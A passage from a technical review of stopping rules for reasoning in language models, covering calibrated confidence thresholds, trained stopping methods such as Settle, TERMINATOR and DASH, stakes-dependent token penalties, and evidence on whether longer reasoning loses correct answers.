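The loss counts errors as a share of all questions, including those on which the trace never reached the upper threshold. At 0.95, the model gave 270 confident answers and 17 were wrong, which is 3.4% of all questions but 6.3% of the confident answers. The second figure is the error rate for users who receive a confident answer, and a designer who wants to limit it has to calibrate it directly.

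The correction in step 3 also assumes a single threshold chosen beforehand. Wang and colleagues note that a search through several candidates may need a stricter correction. In the example, dividing δ by four, the number of candidates, would raise the correction to 6.6 points, and 0.95 would narrowly fail. Dong and colleagues avoid this increase by testing candidates in a fixed order, from most to least cautious, and stopping at the first failure. With that method, 0.99 and 0.95 would pass, and the search would stop when 0.90 failed.

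### Tests of the procedure

Wang and colleagues tested the procedure with Qwen3-8B on 1,011 AIME competition problems. For each of 40 random splits, they calibrated on 50 problems and measured the risk on the rest. With the correction, the measured risk stayed below the chosen limit. Without it, the average risk was acceptable, but many individual runs exceeded the limit, especially for the lower threshold.

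With fifty calibration problems and a δ of 5%, the correction is 17 percentage points, so no threshold could meet a limit stricter than 17%, even if no errors occurred during calibration.

To find out when the lower threshold is useful, the researchers mixed solvable and unsolvable questions from AIME and GPQA in different proportions. They called a question solvable if the model reached the right answer within its full budget. With three solvable questions to each unsolvable one, the upper threshold alone produced most of the savings. When half or more of the questions were unsolvable, many traces never became confident and ran to the end of the budget. Adding the lower threshold then saved many tokens at similar accuracy. Reasoning stopped at the upper threshold for most solvable questions and at the lower threshold for most unsolvable ones.

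A better confidence signal lets the procedure save more, because with a poor signal only a very high threshold meets the limit. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) applied the same kind of two-threshold control to a model trained to report better-calibrated confidence. The model's accuracy followed the chosen targets more closely than that of models trained with two other methods, and it used fewer tokens at similar accuracy.

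### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least 1 − δ, calibration will produce a threshold whose average loss over future questions is within the limit. This guarantee requires future questions to come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. It applies to the average over all questions, so errors may be more frequent on some kinds of questions than others.

Suppose a system receives 900 routine questions and 100 high-stakes ones. If it answers 2% of the routine questions and 30% of the high-stakes questions wrongly, it makes 18 + 30 = 48 errors. The overall error rate is 4.8%, which satisfies a 5% limit, but the limit doesn't protect the people who asked the high-stakes questions. This imbalance is plausible wherever high-stakes questions are harder or more unusual than the rest.

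A change in the questions can also break the guarantee. Dong and colleagues calibrated stopping rules on one benchmark and used them on another. In 18 of 44 such pairs, the rule lost more than the permitted 5% of questions. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the loss below the limit in every pair. Wang and colleagues' corrected thresholds stayed within their limits when moved between AIME and GPQA. A large correction leaves a margin that can absorb some change, but the margin isn't guaranteed to be large enough. Wang and colleagues also found that calibrating on short traces and then using the thresholds on longer ones weakened control of the lower threshold, whose shape depends on the length of the reasoning.

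The guarantee also depends on which loss the designer limits. Dong and colleagues limit only the questions that the model gets wrong because it stopped early. They count stopping as safe if full reasoning would also have been wrong, and they train their classifier on that basis. This is reasonable for an operator who wants to save tokens without making the service worse. But on GPQA Diamond, full reasoning by Qwen3-8B was right only 61% of the time, so a rule that lost no correct answers by stopping early could still get 39% of the questions wrong. For high-stakes questions, the limit has to apply to wrong answers, as it does with Wang's upper loss.

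### Calibrating high-stakes questions separately

A designer can calibrate high-stakes questions separately, with a stricter limit on error. The guarantee then covers the average error among those questions, so accurate answers to routine questions can no longer offset errors on high-stakes ones.

The main obstacle is the number of held-out questions required. Wang's correction works for any loss between 0 and 1, but when each answer is either right or wrong, the binomial test that Dong and colleagues use needs far fewer questions. If the true error rate were 5%, the probability of no errors on 59 questions would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. With no errors on 59 questions, a threshold therefore passes a 5% limit at 95% confidence. The table gives the minimum number of high-stakes questions for stricter limits, also at 95% confidence.

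| Error limit | Hoeffding correction, no errors | Binomial test, no errors | Binomial test, one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 600 | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 14,979 | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | about 1.5 million | 2,995 | 4,742 |

In Wald's coin example, cutting the error target from 5% to 0.1% took less than two and a half times as many tosses. Verifying the same improvement here takes about fifty times as many questions with the binomial test, and 2,500 times as many with Hoeffding's correction. Raising a threshold therefore takes much less work than showing that it is high enough. In areas such as medicine or law, each question also needs an expert-checked answer.

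The questions also have to be independent, so ten versions of the same drug-dosage question count for much less than ten unrelated ones. They should come from the requests the system receives, since a standard benchmark may have a different mix of topics and difficulty.

The system then has to recognise a high-stakes question before it decides when to stop. If it uses a classifier, every high-stakes question the classifier misses gets the looser threshold for routine questions. The designer should measure those misses and include them in the total risk. Dividing high-stakes questions further, such as into drug doses and legal deadlines, gives more specific protection, but each group needs its own set of calibration questions.

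The operator also has to repeat the calibration when the model or the mix of questions changes. Dong and colleagues suggest regular audits that run both early exit and full reasoning on a labelled sample of recent questions. For high-stakes questions, an audit should also count the cases where both gave the wrong answer.

Sometimes no useful threshold will pass. Letting the trace run to its natural end is then a safe fallback under Dong's measure, because full reasoning cannot get a question wrong by stopping early, but the error rate may still be high. If full reasoning is wrong on 10% of the high-stakes questions, a system with a 1% limit has to withhold most of those wrong answers, so it also needs a calibrated threshold for answering after a trace finishes. If confidence cannot separate the wrong answers from the right ones, the system should send the questions to a person or an independent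 checker.

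## Models trained to decide when to stop

DEER and similar rules monitor a trace from outside and compare some measure of confidence with a threshold. Designers can instead train the model to end its own reasoning at a suitable point. They then set a penalty or a weight during training rather than a threshold, and that choice applies to every later query.

### Halting units before reasoning models

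Recurrent neural networks read a sequence one item at a time and normally make one update per item. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) introduces a method that allows several. After each update, an extra output called the halting unit produces a number between 0 and 1, and the network moves to the next item once these numbers add up to at least 0.99. If they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, it stops after the third update. It then averages its three outputs with weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, with the last weight reduced from 0.4 so that they add up to 1.

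Without a penalty, such a network would compute for as long as it could. Graves therefore trained it to minimise

prediction error + τ × (number of updates + last weight).

In the example, the time in brackets is 3.2. The last weight is useful because training can reduce it smoothly, whereas the number of updates changes only in jumps.

One task was to decide whether a list of up to 64 ones and minus ones had an odd number of ones. Networks limited to a single update were wrong almost 40% of the time, while those trained with a time penalty τ of 0.03 or less had an average error rate under 5%. When τ was too high, networks spent about the same time on every list and failed on the long ones. On Wikipedia text, the method used no extra updates on random ID numbers, where more computation could not improve the prediction, which resembles the best policy of guessing immediately on a hopeless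 question.

The results depended heavily on τ, and Graves had no obvious way to choose it. He suggested that a more principled choice should be possible if the financial costs of time and error were known.

In *PonderNet*, Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021) objected that prediction error and computing time are in different units. At each step, their network outputs the probability of halting there if it has not already halted. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, it halts at the first step 20% of the time, the second 40% (0.8 × 0.5) and the third 32% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8). Training minimises the average error over these possible stopping points, plus a penalty for departing from a preset distribution of stopping times.

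The designer sets the average of that distribution, such as ten steps, which is easier to interpret than τ. The network can still depart from this average, and it settled at about three steps on a version of the same task. But a preferred number of steps doesn't account for how serious an error would be. PonderNet's training can also be unstable. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), a PonderNet-style method trained on binary addition often collapsed towards an almost fixed stopping time.

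### Settle and the end-of-reasoning token

A reasoning model stops reasoning and starts its answer by writing a special token. *Settle* trains the probability of that token, so at inference the model needs no trial answers or added network to decide when to stop.

The training labels come from trial answers at up to 40 points in each finished trace, mostly paragraph breaks. A point is labelled "stop" if its answer is already stable, and "continue" otherwise. In one trace about a pie chart, the trial answer reached the correct 107 degrees after 1,235 tokens, changed to 106, then returned to 107 at 1,573 tokens and stayed there, so the "stop" labels begin at that point.

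If p is the probability of the end token at a labelled point, the loss there is

−w ln p for "stop", and −ln(1 − p) for "continue".

A second term, with its own weight λ, keeps the model's predictions elsewhere close to the original model's. Without this term, the trained model repeated end tokens or gave no final answer, and its accuracy fell to 0.03%.

The weight w determines how readily the model stops. Suppose that, at points of a certain kind, the answer is stable with probability q. The average loss is then −wq ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is smallest when

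p/(1 − p) = w × q/(1 − q).

The odds of stopping are therefore w times the odds that the answer is stable.

| Weight, w | Probability of stopping when q is 50% | Value of q at which stopping becomes more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.025 | 2% | 98% |

With w at 0.10, stopping too early counts as ten times as bad as continuing too long. The model samples its next token, so there is no sharp threshold for stopping. If q stays at 50% for ten successive points and the model samples directly from the formula's probabilities, it has a 61% chance of stopping at one of them. The formula describes ideal training, which a real model only approximates.

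*Settle* trained Qwen3-4B on 1,000 traces from 50 problems, which took about an hour on one H100 processor. The table compares it with DEER on the same model and the same MATH-500 questions. DEER's token counts include its trial answers.

| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 93.9% | 4,828 |
| DEER, threshold 0.95, default checks | 94.8% | 3,653 |
| DEER, threshold 0.95, more checks | 94.8% | 3,153 |
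| DEER, threshold 0.95, more checks, a quarter of the token limit | 92.7% | 2,658 |
| Settle, w = 0.10 | 94.4% | 2,904 |
| Settle, w = 0.25 | 93.6% | 2,355 |

With w set to 0.10, Settle used 8% fewer tokens than the better of DEER's two full-budget versions but was 0.4 percentage points less accurate. These accuracies count traces that ran out of tokens as wrong. When the researchers prompted those traces for an answer, full reasoning reached 95.2%, DEER 94.8% and Settle 94.7%, so Settle's apparent gain over full reasoning came from finishing more often. Settle has a clearer advantage in speed when a server handles many questions together. In batches of 32, it completed 100 problems in 302 seconds, compared with 324 for full reasoning and 521 for DEER.

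Training the model to decide when to stop also worked much better than training it to imitate shortened traces. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same source traces, cut at the first stable answer, reached only 87.5% accuracy at almost the same length as Settle with a w of 0.25.

Settle learns from agreement among the model's own answers, so a wrong answer that never changes also gets the label "stop". This happened at 689 of 40,000 labelled points. Stopping there doesn't reduce accuracy, but these labels don't teach the model to abstain or seek new evidence when an error would have serious consequences.

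### The first appearance of an answer, and drifting away from it

In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe to recognise when the final answer has first appeared. They used a language model to find the earliest point in each finished trace where the reasoning reached the final answer. The probe, a copy of the reasoning model's last layer with a small classifier added, learned to predict at every token whether that point had passed. Reasoning ends when most of the last ten predictions are positive.

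The method shortened traces by an average of 14 to 55% on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming. On MATH-500, it cut Qwen3-8B's average response time from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds. It saved less on unfamiliar material. A probe trained only on programming shortened traces by 4% on the science questions in GPQA.

In the pie-chart trace, 107 first appears before the model switches to 106 and back. Labelling that first appearance as the stopping point saves more tokens, but a probe that sees only the trace so far has less evidence that the answer will last. *Settle* tested a similar choice, using known correct answers for the labels. Requiring an answer to stay correct gave 94.0% accuracy at 2,406 tokens, while requiring it only to be correct at the time gave 93.1% at 2,312. This favours waiting for stability, although the ranking varied under a tighter token limit.

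Neither type of label teaches the model to keep a correct answer that it would otherwise abandon. If a trace reaches the correct answer, 109, but ends with 119, TERMINATOR's label marks the point where 119 first appears, and Settle's "stop" labels begin once 119 is stable. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to discourage models from abandoning correct answers. Their method, DASH, modifies GRPO, which generates a group of traces for each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Ordinary GRPO rewards or penalizes every token in a trace equally.

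DASH divides the trace wherever the model commits to an answer. Suppose the correct answer is 109 and a trace commits to 99, then 109, then 109 again, and finally 119. DASH rewards the reasoning that led from 99 to 109, gives a smaller reward for confirming 109, and penalises the reasoning that led to 119. In one version, the penalty triples over the first two-thirds of that last segment. The whole trace also gets partial credit, which shrinks the longer the trace continues after leaving the correct answer.

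The best-performing version of DASH, which omits the growing penalty, raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 58.1% to 59.5%. Accuracy rose on three benchmarks but fell from 50.3% to 47.5% on AIME 2025. Responses stayed almost exactly the same length, but phrases that mark a switch from one approach to another became 41% less common. DASH therefore seems to change how the model uses its reasoning more than when it stops. It also requires questions with known answers, whereas the main versions of Settle and TERMINATOR need only the model's own answers.

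### A stopping signal that sampling may hide

In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) propose that models already have a signal for when to stop, but that ordinary sampling hides it. Ordinary sampling picks each token using only the model's probabilities for that token. The researchers instead extended several partial reasoning traces in parallel and kept those with the highest average log probability over all their tokens so far. For comparison, they also tested a version that scored each trace by its newest token alone.

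| Method, on 100 MATH-500 questions | Accuracy | Average response length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84% | 3,419 tokens |
| Search by newest token | 79% | 2,129 tokens |
| Search by whole trace | 92% | 2,609 tokens |

When the end token became a candidate in the whole-trace search, it tended to rank first, and did so more consistently when the search kept more traces. Huang and colleagues conclude that a good short trace can end with a token that looks unlikely on its own, so sampling often misses that trace. However, the search also changes the reasoning before the end token, so the gain in accuracy may come partly from better reasoning. The gain therefore doesn't show that the model could have recognised the right stopping point in its ordinary traces.

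*Settle* tests this more directly by comparing points at the same token count in different traces, one where the answer was correct and stayed correct and one where it was not. The original Qwen3-4B gave the first point a higher end-token probability only 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. After an hour of training on 50 problems with a w of 0.10, the figure was 81%. The 51% result and the earlier one concern different models, but they are compatible if the original model's information about stopping is spread over the trace or its activations and hardly affects the next-token probability.

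Training can also make the short traces more common. Huang and colleagues used their search to produce two of the eight traces in each training group. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B reached 95.0% accuracy on MATH-500 with 3,015 tokens, compared with 93.6% and 4,470 tokens after ordinary GRPO. On the harder OlympiadBench, its traces were about half as long as the original model's, but its accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower.

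### One price for every mistake

Many training methods reward short answers directly. In the simplest version, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and each token subtracts a fixed amount k. The model does best if it continues only while further reasoning raises its chance of being right by more than k per token. With a k of 0.00001, another 1,000 tokens are worthwhile only if they raise that chance by more than one percentage point.

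This penalty implicitly sets a threshold by fixing R, the amount of time worth spending to avoid an error, at 1/k tokens, which is 100,000 here. Those tokens cost $4 at Fable 5.2's price, so a model trained this way treats every mistake as costing $4, whether the question is about a film or a drug dose. It can still think longer about hard questions when the extra reasoning helps, but higher stakes give it no reason to.

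Some length rewards vary the penalty per token from question to question. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained language models partly on traces cut short, an approach inspired by evidence-accumulation models of human decisions. Among the correct traces for each question, the shortest gets the largest bonus and the longest the smallest. Suppose the bonus ranges from 1 down to 0.5. If correct traces run from 500 to 1,000 tokens, each extra token lowers the bonus by 0.001. If they run from 2,000 to 12,000, each extra token lowers it by 0.00005, or one-twentieth as much. The penalty per token therefore depends on the spread of lengths, which may reflect difficulty, but not on the harm a wrong answer would do.

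### A price that depends on the stakes

If a mistake costs S dollars and a token costs c dollars, R is S/c tokens, so the right token penalty is c/S. If a mistake costs a hundred times as much, the penalty per token should be one-hundredth as large.

The effect on length depends on how quickly reasoning removes errors. Suppose the error rate after n tokens is 10% + 50% × e^(−n/2,000), where the 10% is errors that no amount of reasoning corrects. The best length is then 2,000 × ln(0.5S/(2,000c)) tokens, where S is the cost of a wrong answer and c is the price per token, here $40 per million.

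| Cost of a mistake | Best trace length | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 1,800 tokens | 30% |
| $4 | 6,400 tokens | 12% |
| $400 | 15,600 tokens | 10% |

A model trained with the $4 penalty would stop after 6,400 tokens on all three questions. On the $400 question, another 9,200 tokens would cost 37 cents and reduce the expected loss from errors by about $8. On the 40-cent question, stopping at 1,800 tokens would save 18 cents of computation and add 7 cents of expected loss. Even at the best length, errors that reasoning cannot correct leave an expected loss of about $40 on the $400 question, so the model also needs the option to abstain.

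The model must be able to tell the stakes from its input. If two questions look the same but have different stakes, training can only teach it a policy for the average stakes. The prompt could state the stakes, or a classifier could estimate them, and training would need examples in which the same question appears with different stakes.

GRPO can cancel changes to the reward for high-stakes questions because it usually divides the differences between rewards by their standard deviation within the group. Multiplying the whole reward for such a question by ten therefore changes nothing. Lowering only the token penalty also fails when every trace in the group is right, because the rewards then differ only because of length and the division cancels the penalty's size. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 traces will contain no errors, and those groups would encourage shorter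 reasoning just as strongly at high stakes as at low ones. Dr. GRPO, the variant behind DASH's best result, avoids this problem by omitting the division.

The training in Settle, TERMINATOR, DASH and Han's method doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be. Settle would be fairly easy to adapt, since the designer could use a smaller weight, w, for high-stakes training questions. Its results show one weight does not suit every task. On 128 harder competition problems, a w of 0.10 lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 80.5%, while 0.025 kept it within one percentage point of the original model's. A smaller w would still not prevent the model from stopping on a stable wrong answer.

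### Adjusting a learned rule

An operator of an open model can partly inspect Settle's rule by reading the end token's probability at every step. The formula for w also suggests a way to adjust the rule without retraining, because adding a constant to the end token's score before sampling multiplies the token's odds, as changing w does. Subtracting ln 2.5, or about 0.92, should make a model trained with a w of 0.25 stop about as readily as one trained with 0.10. This is an approximation, so the operator would have to measure the resulting error rate.

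Stopping a model at a sharp cutoff can lower its accuracy. *Settle* tested a variant trained on correct answers, with a w of 0.25, by stopping it whenever the end-token probability reached 0.5. On a separate set of 500 problems, this variant scored 94.7%, compared with 96.3% for the original model. A rule that stops at the first crossing has many chances to stop too early, even if each individual probability is reasonable.

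An explicit threshold may not offer much control either. On Qwen3-4B, lowering DEER's threshold from 0.95 to 0.50 reduced the average response from 3,688 tokens to 3,470 and left accuracy at about 94.9%. Changing how often DEER checked had a larger effect.

TERMINATOR's separate probe is easier to adjust, because an operator can change its cutoff or the number of positive predictions required without altering the reasoning model. Nagle and colleagues say the method needs no thresholds tuned on new data, but the weighting used in training still implies a threshold, because it gives the tokens before and after the answer equal total influence. If 60% of training tokens come after the answer's first appearance, a perfectly trained probe with a cutoff of 0.5 predicts that the answer has appeared once the actual chance exceeds 60%. That figure depends on the mix of training traces and doesn't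 reflect how serious an error would be.

Reinforcement learning methods such as DASH train the stopping rule into the model's weights, so the operator has no cutoff to adjust. The operator can still impose a token limit, or force longer reasoning by suppressing the end token, as Jurayj and colleagues did. If a model does provide a readable score, the operator can calibrate a cutoff for it as for any other confidence score.

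## Whether longer reasoning loses correct answers

Settle and TERMINATOR save tokens, whereas DASH tries to stop a model from abandoning a correct answer. How often models do that affects how high any evidence threshold should be. High stakes can justify extra reasoning if it only wastes tokens, but if it leads models to abandon correct answers, a high threshold could cause the errors it is supposed to prevent.

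Many researchers believe that too much reasoning lowers accuracy. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, peaks, and then falls.

### The evidence that accuracy falls

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) make the most direct case that longer reasoning loses correct answers, in *When More Thinking Hurts*. They used the same two models as Jurayj and colleagues and forced trace length in the same way, but with 60 AIME problems and lengths of up to 16,000 tokens.

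| Reasoning tokens | Accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-32B | Accuracy of s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% | 24.8% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% |

The diminishing returns are clear, but the fall at the end is weak evidence that longer reasoning loses correct answers. One problem in 60 is worth 1.7 points, so R1's drop of 0.9 points is about half a problem. The paper's counts of changed answers also don't fit this table. Between 12,000 and 16,000 tokens, it reports 79 changes from right to wrong and 24 from wrong to right, a net loss of 55 right answers on a set of 60 problems. On GPQA Diamond, R1's accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, a drop of about five questions out of 198.

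Zhou, Ling and colleagues also read 80 cases in which R1 had changed a right answer to a wrong one. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered the right answer and rejected it. On one counting problem, it had the correct answer, 220, after 4,000 tokens, but then considered whether it had overcounted and settled on 198. Models clearly can reason themselves out of correct answers, but a sample made up only of such cases can't show how often this happens.

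When no length was forced on it, R1 correctly answered 71.9% of the problems where it wrote fewer than 4,000 tokens and 44.7% of those where it wrote more than 12,000. This comparison mixes easy problems with hard ones.

Comparing several traces for the same question removes that difference in difficulty. In *To Think or Not to Think*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 64 answers to each question from three Qwen3 models. They compared the length of each answer with the average length of the correct answers to the same question. Length mattered mostly on questions where more than 25% but no more than 75% of the answers were right. On these questions, accuracy was highest near that average and lower for much shorter or longer answers.

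This result is partly arithmetic. If a model always gets a question right, its accuracy on that question can't vary with length, and Qwen3-8B answered 357 of the 500 MATH-500 questions correctly in all 64 attempts. Only 20 to 36 of the 500 were partly solvable, depending on the model. Even among traces for the same question, one may be long because its reasoning had already gone wrong.

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B with a reward for short answers, and its accuracy rose on many of the questions that it had got right 25 to 50% of the time. But the training also rewarded correct answers, so the shorter traces may not have caused the improvement. Their method, CARE, splits 16 answers to each training question into a shorter and a longer half, then rewards shorter answers if the shorter half was more accurate and longer answers if the longer half was. Qwen3-4B trained with CARE averaged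 57.4% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 54.8% with ordinary GRPO, and used 11% fewer tokens.

### Commitment and verdict

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, compare two probabilities at the same point in a trace. The commitment is the chance that the answer is right if the model stops now. The verdict is the chance that its final answer will be right if it continues. The average accuracy gained by stopping is the difference between them:

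gain from stopping now = commitment − verdict.

Suppose two reasoning traces each have a 50% chance of reaching a correct final answer if they continue. If stopped now, the first has a 75% chance of answering correctly and the second has a 25% chance, so stopping raises accuracy by 25 percentage points on the first and lowers it by 25 on the second. A program that forecasts only whether the final answer will be right gives both traces the same forecast, although it should stop the first and continue the second.

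Tracking the verdict over time doesn't solve this, because an accurate forecast has no predictable trend (mathematicians call it a martingale). If a model were likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one, an accurate forecast would already be lower for that reason. The verdict can therefore stay at 50% while the commitment falls from 75% to 50%, so a steady verdict doesn't show that continuing is harmless.

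The stakes determine how large a gain in accuracy has to be to justify its tokens. If R is again the number of tokens worth spending to avoid an error, continuing is worthwhile only if

(verdict − commitment) × R > expected number of further tokens.

Suppose the commitment is 91%, the verdict is 92% and the trace has about 2,000 tokens left. If R is 100,000, the gain of one percentage point is worth 1,000 tokens, so the model should stop. If R is ten times as high, the gain is worth 10,000 tokens, so the model should continue. If the commitment is higher than the verdict, the model should stop however high R is.

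Most stopping rules estimate only one of the two probabilities. DEER estimates the commitment from confidence in a trial answer. Davidov and colleagues estimate the verdict, which suits their rule because it compares continuing with abstaining. A program choosing between answering now and continuing generally needs both. The commitment is enough by itself if it is close to 100% and the estimate is well calibrated, because a model that is 98% likely to be right can gain at most two percentage points from further reasoning.

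### How often models lost a correct answer

Zhou, Rong and Lin measured the gap with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model, on MATH-500. They limited each trace to 4,096 tokens and took a trial answer every 512 tokens. In 379 traces, the model gave a correct trial answer within the first 2,048 tokens. The researchers generated four new continuations from the first such point in each trace. They chose these points without looking at how the original traces ended, because selecting traces that ended in wrong answers would have exaggerated the loss.

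The trial answer was right at all of these points, and the continuations ended with a right answer 96.4% of the time, so continuing lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the 379 points, so all the losses came from the other 31. At the 12 points where the original trace had ended with a wrong answer, new continuations kept the right answer 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% at the other points.

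Losses were similarly concentrated in a larger batch of eight new traces for each of the 367 harder problems. Of the 2,936 traces, 100 (3.4%) had a right trial answer early on but ended wrong, and ten problems accounted for 40% of these losses. On five problems, the model lost a right answer in at least five of its eight traces. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes an earlier theory in which errors build up with each reasoning step, at a rate that depends on the step's difficulty. A risk that varies by problem fits the concentration much better than a uniform risk.

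A stopping rule can't simply recover the 3.6 points, because it has to be applied without knowing which trial answers are right. Stopping early would also cut off traces that haven't yet reached the right answer. In the larger batch, 249 traces had no right trial answer in the first 2,048 tokens but finished with a right answer. That is about two and a half times the 100 traces that had a right trial answer but did not finish with one.

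### A false hint in the middle of a trace

Zhou, Rong and Lin also tried to make the model abandon correct answers. At 90 of the points where it had the right answer, they inserted a sentence in which the model seemed to notice an error and named a wrong answer as the correct one. At 60 of these points, the wrong answer was one the model had given on the same problem in another run. At the other 30, it was the right answer plus one.

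| | Answer right | Answer matches the false hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trial answer immediately after the hint | 32.2% | 64.4% |
| Final answer after continuing | 93.6% | 5.0% |
| Final answer without the hint | 94.4% | not applicable |

After the hint, the model usually repeated the false correction if it had to answer at once, but it nearly always recovered if given time. Telling the model only that an earlier step was wrong had little effect even on its immediate answers, 91.7% of which were still right.

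This experiment is good evidence that a model should keep reasoning when new text conflicts with an answer it has already worked out. A rule that stopped at the first confident trial answer could have accepted the false one, and a rule that stopped after a burst of words such as "wait" could have cut the model off before it corrected the error. However, the experiment used problems the model usually solved, and the model could check the false answer by redoing the mathematics. It may recover less often from a false claim it can't check.

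### Why accuracy can fall while answers improve

Many graphs of accuracy against length count only the traces still running at each length. Easy problems tend to finish early with right answers, so harder problems make up a growing share of the remaining traces. Accuracy on the graph can then fall even if no trace gets worse.

Suppose ten traces are still running at 2,048 tokens and seven have the right trial answer. Five of those seven then finish. Of the five traces that continue, two already have the right answer, and one more reaches it by 2,560 tokens.

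| | All ten traces at 2,048 tokens | The five that continue, at 2,048 tokens | The same five at 2,560 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 7 of 10 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 40% | 60% |

The graph falls from 70% to 60%, even though the number of right answers among all ten traces rises from seven to eight. Selection lowers the graph by 30 points, because 70% of all ten traces are right at the moment when only 40% of the five that continue are. Changes in the answers then raise it by 20 points, as accuracy among those five improves from 40% to 60%.

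Zhou, Rong and Lin applied the same split to six reasoning models and added up the changes over successive checkpoints. The figures below are in percentage points. They are for MATH-500 between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens unless otherwise noted in the row.

| Model | Change in accuracy on the graph | Due to changed answers | Due to selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −8.3 | +8.5 | −16.8 |
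| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −4.4 | +20.0 | −24.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −9.3 | +16.6 | −25.9 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | −7.5 | +9.1 | −16.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −2.6 | +7.6 | −10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | +7.1 | +8.7 | −1.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, OlympiadBench | −4.4 | +7.3 | −11.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 4,096 to 16,384 tokens | −28.6 | +7.9 | −36.5 |

In every row, the traces that kept running improved on balance, and selection caused any fall. The last row is less certain than the others. Its 95% interval for the effect of changed answers runs from −4.4 to +21.8, so at long lengths the answers may have stopped improving or become slightly worse.

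Token limits also affect comparisons of traces by their natural length. When Zhou, Rong and Lin sorted the 1.5B model's traces by length, accuracy fell by 9.1 points for every additional 512 tokens. Among traces that ended on their own, it fell by only 2.4 points per 512 tokens. Most of the decline came from traces that were cut off at the token limit.

They suggest that selection largely explains the falling curves in earlier research. Selection can explain the natural-length figures in *When More Thinking Hurts*, but not its table of AIME results, because for that table every problem was forced to every length and no trace could drop out. The doubts about that table concern the size of the fall and the inconsistent counts.

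### How much perfect stopping would gain

An oracle, a hypothetical stopping rule with access to the correct answers, shows how much accuracy early stopping could add. Zhou, Rong and Lin's oracle stopped each trace at its first correct trial answer and let traces that had none run to the limit. It raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5B model and from 77.5% to 80.0% for the 7B model. The test sets had only 110 and 80 traces, respectively, so each gain amounts to two traces.

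Real rules did worse, and none of the 44 versions the researchers could test on the 1.5B model improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Voting among all of a trace's trial answers lowered accuracy to 71.8%, which suggests that later answers were generally better than earlier ones. The comparison left out rules like DEER that depend on token probabilities, which the researchers had not saved. DEER's reported accuracy gains may come partly from traces that would otherwise have run out of tokens, as Settle's apparent gain did.

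Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) report a much larger estimate in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They took a trial answer at every line break in the reasoning and stopped at the first correct one. This raised Qwen3's accuracy from 58.3% to 91.7% on AIME 2025 and from 55.8% to 77.9% on GPQA. They conclude that models often reach a correct answer and then lose it.

But checking a model's trial answers against the answer key this often also counts lucky guesses. Ten independent random guesses among four options have a 94% chance of including the right one. Successive trial answers are far from independent, but Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged about 125 steps, so the model had many chances to choose the right option without good reason. The same problem arises with a committee of models, whose answers may nearly always include the right one without showing which it is.

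Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck doesn't explain the lost answers. In their tests with images, models lost right answers more often on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), although guessing is easier with a few options. This makes pure guessing unlikely, but a model may try several candidates on an open-ended question, and the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. They also tested a rule that stopped the model once its answer had not changed for five steps, which needed no answer key. Average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%.

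In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) took 16 trial answers at each point in a reasoning trace, instead of one, to reduce the role of luck. They tested six open models with 16 traces per question and compared the best point in each trace with its end.

| Benchmark | Average loss from the best point to the end |
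|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1.8 points |
| AIME (2024 to 2026) | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 12.4 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 17.0 points |

The MATH-500 figure is close to the oracle's gain in Zhou, Rong and Lin's test, although these traces could be eight times as long. The losses on the other benchmarks are much larger, so the reassuring result may apply mainly to fairly easy mathematics.

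These larger figures are probably too high, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to exceed the true value. Suppose a model's chance of being right is 50% at each of 30 points and never changes. With 16 trial answers per point, the best point will score about 75% on average, which looks like a loss of 25 percentage points by the end. If the true chance is close to 100%, the scores vary little, so the exaggeration is small. The exaggeration is therefore likely to be larger on GPQA, where models are less certain, than on MATH-500.

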